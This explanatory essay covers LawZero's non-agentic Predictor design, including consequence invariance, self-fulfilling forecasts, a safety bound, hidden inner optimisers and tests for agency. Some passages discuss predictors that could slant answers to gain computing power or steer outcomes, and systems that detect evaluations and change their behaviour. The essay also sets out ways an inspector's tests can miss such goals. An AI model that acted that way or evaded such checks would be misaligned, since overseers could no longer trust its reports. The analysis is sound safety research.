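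Training starts from random weights, not from an existing language model, and moves the Predictor towards the posterior for the fixed dataset. Consequence invariance forbids any signal that rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that predicted effects must be excluded because a system that anticipated its own future errors could reduce them by slanting its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power.

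The rule also applies when engineers choose between saved versions of the network. They may compare how well the versions fit the fixed data, but not what happened after they deployed each one. A company that replaced a Predictor because customers disliked the results of its forecasts would break this rule. Engineers may add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

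### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Take every possible history of the world, and exchange some futures for others that had the same prior probability, leaving the past alone. Call this exchange σ. For a Predictor Q, let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the exchanged question. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

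J(σQ) = J(Q)

for every such exchange. The training updates must treat Q and σQ alike as well.

Suppose a fair coin will be tossed next year, and σ swaps heads and tails. An objective that gave a higher score to Predictors whose answers led to heads would score them differently after the swap, so it fails the test. The exact posterior passes because it is a ratio of two prior probabilities, both of which include the training data. The swap leaves prior probabilities unchanged, and it doesn't affect the data because they lie in the past.

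In another of their examples, a counter moves one step right or left at a time. It steps right with whatever probability the Predictor releases, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in this range comes true, so a perfectly accurate Predictor could steer the counter by choosing which one to release. If the Predictor is invariant to swapping left and right, any push it gives at position 3 must be matched by an equal and opposite push at −3. It then cannot steer the counter to 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right from both positions. It can still steer the counter towards 0, which requires pushing left from 3 and right from −3.

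The protection is therefore only as good as the available symmetries. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out this limit and add that outsiders would find it hard to certify invariance from a system's answers. They require only the training process to have the symmetry, because a half-trained Predictor will nearly always break it through ordinary errors. It is still an open question how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

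### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Some predictions change the outcome they are about. Suppose the system predicts the probability of a bank run, in which depositors all rush to withdraw their money, and the depositors will hear that prediction. If the figure is below 0.5, they stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or more, many of them panic and the probability is 0.9.

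A released figure of 0.3 would be wrong, because the true probability would then be 0.1. Only 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed points, meaning figures that remain correct after people hear them. Accuracy can't be used to choose between them, because both have an expected loss of 0.325 under log loss, a common penalty for forecasts. But one would probably leave the bank safe and the other would probably ruin it, so the choice of figure largely determines whether the bank survives.

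Changing the example slightly shows why LawZero keeps real outcomes out of training. If panic made a run 99 per cent likely, the fixed points would be 0.1 and 0.99, and the expected loss at 0.99 would be only 0.056. A system trained to minimise its loss on what happens after its forecasts would learn to announce 0.99, because a near-certain run is easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses the game on purpose.

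In the July 2026 design, the Predictor does not choose between the fixed points. It answers a separate question for each possible figure q, namely how probable a run would be if the system released q. Each question has one correct answer, 0.1 for every q below 0.5 and 0.9 for the rest. The scaffold then looks for figures that satisfy

q = Q(run | do(released figure = q))

and finds both 0.1 and 0.9. It must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and these may include safety. If the designers have listed bank runs as a harm, the scaffold can release 0.1.

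The scaffold is agentic under the working definition when it does this, because it selects an output for its effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept this kind of agency as long as it is written in readable code instead of hidden in the weights.

Four months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing a prediction without considering its consequences, such as by picking the one that commits least about the future. In the bank example this rule gives a tie, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from certainty. The rule can still lead to a bad outcome. If calm depositors made the probability of a run 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would pick 0.9, the less certain figure, and probably cause the run.

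The guardrail could also determine which forecast is released. If a run has a probability of 0.2 when the system releases nothing, then releasing a forecast of 0.9 adds 3.6 to the log-odds of a run, and the guardrail would block that forecast. Releasing 0.1 lowers the log-odds. But depositors might take a refusal to answer as bad news. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

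There may also be no fixed point. Suppose the government rescues the bank only if the figure is 0.5 or more, and the probability of a run is 0.1 with a rescue and 0.9 without one. No figure is then correct. The scaffold may release the closest figure, 0.5, which misses by 0.4. Releasing 0.49 instead would add only 0.01 to the error but would raise the probability of a run from 0.1 to 0.9.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different way to deal with self-fulfilling predictions, the counterfactual oracle. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues adopted the idea in their 2025 version of the Scientist AI, for example by asking for the probability of an event assuming that the system's answer is deleted immediately. In the bank example, the only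 answer is then 0.2, so the system has no choice between answers.

The obvious objection is that such an answer will be wrong once people read it. Releasing the answer 0.2 calms depositors and lowers the probability of a bank run to 0.1. If the probability without an announcement were 0.6, releasing that figure would start a panic and raise it to 0.9. A counterfactual oracle's answer can cause a panic even though the oracle has no incentive to cause one.

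The 2026 design avoids this inaccuracy by asking the Predictor about the effects of each possible answer, but it leaves a choice to the scaffold. It also depends on the Predictor being right about the effects of answers that the system may never give. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and including the results in the training data.

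### The safety bound

A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They assess this increase using the posterior rather than the unknown truth about the world.

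They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C, the enrichment factor, is the most that training multiplies that fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in every band before training, and training made them at most a thousand times as common, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

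The hard part is showing that C × R is small, and nobody can yet calculate either number. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

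Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The figure does, and this matters a great deal because a single mistaken belief, perhaps that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors together. The fraction of Predictors with that belief might not be small.

The argument for a small C relies on consequence invariance. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared dangerous Predictors to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player finds a winning sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Training still finds winning strategies when it rewards wins, so their rarity alone offers little protection. LawZero's training would not reward harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they shared some feature that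 speeds up learning.

Researchers could test both claims by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. R is hard to estimate in the low-loss bands, which matter most, because randomly sampling weights almost never produces a network with a low loss. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common such rare cases are.

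The inequality itself requires little more than a finite C. To use it as a safety case, LawZero needs further assumptions:

- The designers have named the harmful event, and it takes many coordinated errors or very large ones. Isolated honest mistakes are outside the argument.
- Training gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so as to make the posterior itself harmful.
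- The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, not just for each answer.

The last assumption does not follow from the guardrail's rule. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1, 50 answers whose effects add together could raise the probability of harm from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues offer a simpler fallback result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior behind its guardrail. This result requires no assumption about C, but it still requires that training converges and that the posterior is safe. It does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, and all real training stops early.

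LawZero's argument rests on how it trains the Predictor and does not require anyone to recognise an algorithm in the weights. Two Predictors in the same loss band might run the same approximate inference algorithm, while only one makes the errors that let a harmful plan through. A policy and a value function inside the Predictor would not count against the argument either, since LawZero may use GFlowNets, which contain both, to search for explanations.

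### Hidden aims

A network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own aim. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider it possible that agency emerges almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would not change the bound. To cause harm, the optimiser would have to distort many safety judgements in a coordinated way, and Predictors that do this are rare in every loss band, whatever causes the distortion. The 2025 paper adds that plotting takes computation, which a network of limited size needs for its predictions.

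The first reply is weaker than it seems, because an inner optimiser is a common cause that would make thousands of errors occur together. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce an internal planner that nobody programmed. But that network was rewarded for finishing levels, and LawZero's training would contain no such reward. This leaves open whether training for accurate prediction alone ever favours a planner with its own aims. The theorem assumes an answer through the size of C.

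The posterior itself could also be a problem, because the best explanation of the data might involve a hidden strategic actor who produced some of them to influence whoever relies on the predictions. A perfectly trained Predictor would then reproduce the actor's influence. Hubinger and colleagues raised a similar problem for language models, which may infer that a hostile AI wrote the text they are continuing.

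Bengio, Cohen and colleagues answer that explanations involving a hidden agent are longer, and that each additional bit halves the prior probability. Ten bits of instructions for the agent would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and a poorer fit to the data would reduce its probability further. But they say this threat needs more research. The 2026 paper adds that if the data did support a hidden actor, the Explainer should include it in its explanations and the posterior should reflect the expected harm, which would make the guardrail more conservative.

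This second answer works for explanations that predict the harm. An explanation that fits all the past data but wrongly predicts that an answer is harmless would get past the guardrail. Only its low prior probability or new data could count against it.

### Knowledge the system cannot put into words

A capable network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). For instance, the network might internally represent that a plan is dangerous, while its answer repeats what a human reviewer would say about the plan.

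LawZero claims only a partial solution. Questions in fact mode are about what is true rather than what a person would say, and the Explainer has to state in plain language the causes it relies on, which people can inspect. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities do not support the conclusion.

Bengio expects that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor may output "unknown" for something it could have worked out, but users can trust it when it is confident that a statement is true or false. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio proposes asking whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, say between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer even though the harm itself is uncertain. If the Predictor is unsure of the range, the guardrail should refuse.

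A one-sided guarantee is useful for a guardrail because needless refusals are better than false reassurance. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and even then the system can give confident wrong answers to rare questions. It also requires words to keep their ordinary meanings inside the system. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of unobserved variables drift. If "harm" came to mean "harm that somebody reported", a truthful answer would no longer protect people from unreported harm. LawZero proposes to test for drift by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements.

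### Agents built on top of the Predictor

Even if the Predictor has no goals, the system around it may have some. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that a scaffold may get proposals from an untrusted AI agent and use the Predictor to screen them, in which case the whole system may be agentic. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor. LawZero is now working on such systems.

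The guardrail might stop some harmful uses, but whoever controls the scaffold can remove it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore say that technical measures are not enough, and call for regulation, legal incentives and international treaties.

Before LawZero published its 2026 papers, Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to AI safety and found that the Scientist AI was one of the two with the fewest general weaknesses. They expect it to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a reason to build something else. LawZero says its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the same training is supposed to improve both. Even if that is true, a Predictor might not be able to compete with agents that learn from the results of their actions.

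## Conditions on queries, variables and outputs that would rule planning out

LawZero can choose how to train its Predictor, but an inspector examining a finished network needs conditions that can be checked after training. The table compares the cases discussed so far by the features that such conditions could refer to.

| Case | Model | Held fixed | Read out | What the output drives | Planning? |
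|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, technician | The robot's moves | Final cell, seen on camera | First move | A report | No |
| Corridor, manager | The same | Final cell, wanted | First move | The robot | Yes |
| Courier, clerk | Routes, the pass, reviews | A good review, received | Route taken | The clerk's records | No |
| Courier, dispatcher | The same | A good review, wanted | Route to take | The courier | Yes, but badly |
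| Boat, filter | Drift and sensor noise | Readings | Position | A display | No |
| Boat, controller | Drift, engine, costs | Estimated position | Push | The engine | Yes |
| Active inference hiker | Paths, views, preferred places | Present position | Path | The hiker's walk | Yes |
| Decision Transformer | Recorded play | State and a high target return | Next action | The game | Yes |
| GFlowNet in the kitchen | Causes of power cuts | The power cut | An explanation | What the household believes | Only over steps in the explanation |
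| Sokoban network | Learned paths for boxes | The board | Next move | The player | Yes |
| Copy of the Sokoban network | The same | A picture of the board | Next move | A forecast on a website | Only as a model of another player |
| Scientist AI Predictor | Causal models of the world | Training data and context | Probability of a statement | The scaffold | No, though the scaffold may |

The technician and the manager do the same calculation, and the only difference is what its output leads to. That difference doesn't always show whether a calculation is planning, because a snow forecast can lead to gritting lorries being sent out even if nobody chose the figure for that purpose.

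A predictor may also have to work out a plan when forecasting someone who plans. The conditions below are therefore meant to exclude only agency, in which a system selects its own outputs for their effects.

1. The evidence contains no desired outcome that the answer could influence.
2. The output does not set any variable that the system is inferring.
3. No factor in the model favours an outcome more than the data support.
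4. The model and the query fix the answer, and nothing picks it for its effects.
5. The identified algorithm accounts for all of the network's output.
6. The surrounding code does not search over answers.

A condition is necessary if every non-agentic system meets it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is non-agentic. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or that it is sufficient.

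### Goals in the query or the model

A ban on desired outcomes in the evidence would rule out the manager's query, which fixes "cell 2" before the robot has moved. It would not rule out the hiker's, where the goal is a preference prior in the model, or the noughts-and-crosses network, which played to win without being asked to after training on its own successes. The ban would also exclude some queries that aren't planning. For example, to predict which way tomorrow's well-reviewed parcels will go, the clerk fixes a good review, which is desirable and still undecided, and gets a probability of 0.576 for the pass. A courier who overheard this figure might change routes and so affect the reviews, but the clerk's calculation doesn't include that effect.

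The second condition is that the variables a system infers are different from the ones it sets. The imitator with the two boxes fails this condition, because it infers which box an expert would open and then opens one itself. But if it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and draws at random, it isn't choosing a box for what is inside, so the condition is not necessary for ruling out planning.

Breaking this condition exposes a system to delusions about its own moves. The remedy is to treat past moves as interventions. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) derives this remedy as a rule for building good agents, so a network that follows it is not necessarily harmless. The condition is also not sufficient to rule out planning. The forecaster with the swimming pool infers rain and cannot change the weather, but still raises the forecast to attract customers.

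The third condition concerns the factors in the model. Fornasiere and colleagues, for example, count a doubled weight on one class as a preference in a classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 40 per cent probability of showing a tumour. Doubling the weight on tumours raises this to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57 per cent. Whoever chose the weight probably had the consequences of a missed tumour in mind, but the classifier would sort the scans the same way whatever the hospital did with the results, so it is not agentic under the working definition.

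Decision Transformer shows that the third condition is not sufficient either. Its model reflects only the recorded games, but the query supplies a goal in the form of a high target return. The first and third conditions together would exclude goals from the query and the model, but a goal can also enter through the choice of answer.

### Goals in the choice of answer

The fourth condition has two parts. The first is that the model and the query determine the answer. This is neither necessary nor sufficient to rule planning out. The manager's calculation meets it and is planning. A scaffold that tosses a coin to choose between the two self-consistent forecasts of a bank run does not meet it, but this choice is not planning, because the coin favours neither outcome. The second part is that nothing picks the answer for its effects. This is necessary and sufficient, but only because it restates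 the definition of a non-agentic system. Bengio and colleagues include both parts in their account of honesty, which also requires predictions to be "non-strategic". An inspector still needs a way to check the second part.

The fifth condition, a complete account of the output, provides evidence that the other conditions hold, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because a controller that we understand completely still steers the boat, and it is not necessary because a harmless network may contain noise that nobody can explain. Small gaps in the evidence matter. A network could answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and give the exact posterior for all but ten, which concern safety and are wrong by 0.9. Its average error would be 0.0009, one twentieth of the average error that Agarwal and colleagues measured in a network that nobody considers suspicious.

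The sixth condition is needed because a predictor that favours no outcome can still be part of an agent. Suppose a program queries a predictor for the probability that each of three actions will succeed. The predictor correctly returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The program executes the action with the highest probability, observes the result and queries the predictor again. If that action later becomes unreliable, the predictor correctly lowers its probability to 0.1, and the program switches to the action with 0.5. Together, the predictor and the program select actions for their effects.

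Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, analyse a similar arrangement from reinforcement learning. A "critic" estimates the reward for each action, and an "actor" chooses actions using those estimates. If a modeller draws only the critic as an agent, the system would appear to have no incentive to influence its surroundings, because the critic's only objective is to estimate accurately. Kenton and colleagues call this a modelling mistake. When they draw the actor and the critic as a single unit, that unit has an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

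A ban on searching over answers is also too strict, because it would exclude a diagnostic program that goes through every possible fault in a car and prints the most probable one. The ban isn't sufficient either, because the Sokoban network searches for routes inside its own weights, without any surrounding code, and a person can do the searching instead of a program by asking about three actions and carrying out the best.

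A predictor that continues a text by an author who is trying to persuade can meet almost all of these conditions and may still be planning. It can have an accurate model, a query that contains no goal, and no search procedure running around it. An inspector therefore has to test directly whether the output depends on its effects, and can use formal definitions of agency to design the test.

### Formal accounts of an agent

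We can apply these definitions to the boat's filter, which sends its estimate to a display, and to the boat's controller, which drives the engine.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A "device" description states which output follows each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what serves it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

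P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all descriptions of that type.

The test used paths through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A path straight to one balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. Paths that ran in circles or turned at each wall fitted the device descriptions far better. A detour of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's path.

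A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The filter and the controller are borderline for the same reason. A short rule describes each of them, and so does a short goal, which is to keep errors small for the filter and to stay in the middle without much effort for the controller. Comparing how simple the rule and the goal are therefore doesn't distinguish the filter from the controller.

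Whether a large network looks like an agent may depend on what the observer knows. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of the network in the Go program AlphaGo would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while the description "it wants to win" is short. If a researcher found a short algorithm in such a network, the mechanical description would also become shorter, and the network would look less like an agent even though it hadn't changed.

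Kenton and colleagues also object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed.

In one example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it tries to go right. If the ice instead reversed three-quarters of all moves, and the mouse had time to learn this, it would try to go left.

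Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. It changes how one variable depends on its causes, keeps everything else the same, and records which decision rules change in response. It then repeats the change after cutting each decision off from everything it affects. If the response disappears, the decision was adapting for the sake of its effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. When the assumptions fail, it may identify agents where there are none.

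If someone wires the boat's engine backwards, a controller with a stored gain of 0.618 keeps sending the same commands, so a boat two metres off course will be 3.24 metres off a minute later. By this definition, the controller alone is not an agent. A designer who knew about the wiring would have reversed the sign of the gain, so the controller and its designer together are an agent. A controller that detected the change and recalculated its gain would be an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which no longer adapts, generally is not.

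The best gain for the filter depends on the drift and the sensor noise but not on the engine, so its designer would not change it if the engine changed. The filter is therefore not an agent with respect to the boat's position, even together with its designer. But the two together are an agent with respect to the error, because the designer chose the gain to keep the error small and would choose another if the sensor became noisier. Their goal is accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues treat the critic as an agent in the same way. An inspector has to ask what a system is trying to influence, since whether it is an agent depends on the variables in the model.

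### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal, the higher its score for that goal.

1. For every average level of success that some policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent pursuers of the goal with all degrees of skill.
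2. Find the one that best predicts what the system does.
3. Take the average log-probability that it gives to the system's actions, and subtract the figure for guessing at random.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving both directions equal probability yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

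If the boat's controller could only push left or right and always pushed towards the middle, it would also score 0.69 for each push. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that its outputs cannot affect. The filter only feeds a display, so it scores 0 for any goal about the boat's position. The copy of the Sokoban network likewise scores 0 for any goal about the boxes.

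The score was also tested on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. With respect to the best-fitting goal, the agent scored 26.1 when 10 per cent of its moves were random, 2.9 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent.

Unlike the definition in *Discovering Agents*, this score counts the controller with a stored gain as goal-directed, because the goal predicts its behaviour well as long as the wiring is normal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change with the conditions. It also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system without randomness can get the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so they see little value in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They similarly criticise the earlier algorithm because it finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller has added separate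 variables for rules, such as how slippery the ice is.

### Incentives to control something

Another approach is to start with a known goal and work out what a system would influence to achieve it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes the variables that an agent has an incentive to control from those it has an incentive to respond to. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive" as an incentive to control a variable as a tool for achieving utility. In a causal diagram, such a variable must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility.

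The controller's push affects the cost through the boat's position, so there is an incentive to control the position, whereas the filter's estimate affects the error directly. If a helmsman steers by the displayed estimate, and engineers train the filter on the errors it makes during that steering, the estimate also affects the error through the helmsman and the boat's position. A boat that moves predictably is easier to locate, so the filter could reduce its error by influencing the helmsman. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of training.

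*Agent Incentives* applies the idea to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to change users' opinions if that leads to more clicks. The paper proposes rewarding it for clicks predicted from users' original opinions instead, which removes the path through their changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that engineers usually build such a click predictor from data on past users, whose clicks reflect how the recommendations influenced them. If people started reacting differently, the predicted clicks and the recommendations would both change. The diagram has no arrow for this because it doesn't show where the click predictor came from.

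### Whether goals can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, all routes are equally good, and the measure can't distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one looking for cheese. The score of 0 doesn't show which the mouse is doing, they say, because 0 is then also the highest possible score. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might only have learned to look for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese.

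They also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but this is weak evidence, because activations are a better place to look. The Sokoban researchers read plans from activations and confirmed them by editing those activations.

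The broader conclusion is that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system. This matters less to an inspector worried about a particular effect. The inspector only has to decide whether the mouse's choices depend on their effects, not whether it wants cheese or yellow things. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would help test for that dependence.

### The changed-consequences test

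The first section proposed testing for agency by changing the effects of an output while keeping everything else the same. The formal accounts help turn this into an experiment.

1. Choose questions whose correct answers don't depend on what the system says. Questions about the past are suitable.
2. Set up two versions of the surroundings in which the same answers lead to different results.
3. Let the system learn which version it is in, by telling it or by retraining it, but give it the same evidence about the questions.
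4. Compare its answers in the two versions. Run each version several times, because retrained networks also differ by chance.
5. Add a version in which the answers have no effect. If a difference was there for the sake of the effects, it should disappear.

The snow example meets the first requirement. Given that the commuter's colleague is late, the probability that it snowed last night is 39 per cent. If the predictor gives a figure above 50 per cent, the town sends out gritting lorries in one version and closes the schools in the other. Neither action can change last night's weather, so a predictor that reports the probability it inferred gives 39 per cent in both versions. If it gives 39 per cent in one and 55 per cent in the other, and the gap disappears when the town ignores the figure, the predictor is choosing its answer for its effects.

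When the output is an action, the inspector can learn more by changing the effects gradually. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses an algorithm that mixes two environments in different proportions to find the point where an optimal agent's choice flips. For the commuter at the bus stop, if a bus comes by 8:10 with probability b, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b), while walking succeeds with probability 0.5. A commuter who plans should switch from waiting to walking when b falls below about 0.43. One who simply walks on days with few buses would probably switch at a different point.

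### False alarms and missed goals

A predictor's answer should change when the facts it depends on change. If the inspector sabotages the third action, the honest predictor's estimate of the probability that it will succeed should fall from 0.7 to 0.1. Forecasts for a bank run should also change if depositors start reacting differently. An inspector who counted every such change as a sign of agency would reject exactly the predictors that model consequences correctly.

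The inspector can avoid this false alarm by comparing each answer with the correct one and counting only the deviations. The sabotaged action's true probability is 0.1, so an answer of 0.1 is no cause for concern, but an answer of 0.4 might be. This requires knowing the correct answer, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

If the inspector counted only deviations as evidence of planning, the manager's calculation would pass, because reversing the robot's wheels and updating the model would change the posterior for the first move exactly as it should. The inspector therefore also has to test the whole arrangement, including whatever acts on the answers, and should count any change in the commands that follows a change in their effects. The program that picks the best of three actions fails this second test, although the predictor inside it passes the test for deviations.

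The description of the new effects can also give away information. If the inspector tells the predictor that the town has gritting lorries ready, the predictor may reasonably take this as a sign of cold weather and raise the probability of snow. To prevent this, the inspector can choose between the two versions at random and tell the predictor that the choice was random.

A positive result is harder to interpret for the predictor that imitates a persuasive author. The text does depend on its expected effects, as the test indicates, but the goal is the predicted author's and may disappear with the next prompt.

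The test can also miss a goal, for several reasons:

- The system may not have learned about the change. The controller with a stored gain passes for this reason, and only recalculating the gain would reveal what its designer wanted.
- The change may not affect which output is best. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so its choices reveal nothing.
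- The system may aim at an effect that the inspector didn't think of, or do so only on a few questions in 10,000.
- The system may notice that it is in a test. LawZero's safety argument cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

### How knowing the algorithm narrows the search

Experiments on behaviour cover only the effects and questions that somebody thought to try, but a researcher who has identified the inference algorithm and knows the model has far fewer places to look for a goal. Any goal must be in the evidence, a factor of the model, the rule that turns the posterior into an output, the part of the output that the algorithm doesn't explain, or whatever surrounds the network. The researcher can read the query, compare the factors with data and examine the surrounding code.

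The reply is stronger for a simple system. Suppose a researcher recovers the complete filter for the drifting boat. Its model has four constants, which describe how the boat's position carries over, how the readings depend on that position, how much the boat drifts and how noisy the sensor is. None of them describes how the estimate affects the boat, and the filter's only other inputs are the readings. The researcher therefore knows, without running the changed-consequences test, that information about new effects could not change the filter's estimates. This holds for every possible reading, including untried ones, and whether or not the filter can detect a test.

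MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this reply. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables its goal concerns, and that this method might still work when conditions change, though in 2024 they thought the field was too young to rely on. The Sokoban researchers have since done some of this for a small network, which builds paths backwards from the target squares.

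If a predictor models the whole world, an inspector can't rule out planning by showing that the model has no term for the effects of its own answers. LawZero's Predictor, for example, has to represent those effects because its guardrail queries it about them. The inspector would instead have to show that the effects influence an answer only when the question is about them, which is much harder.

A network's history can also matter. Kenton and colleagues write that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The boat's controller stores the gain, 0.618, but not the costs from which the designer calculated it. A researcher who found no costs anywhere in a network would still have to ask how training arrived at its weights.
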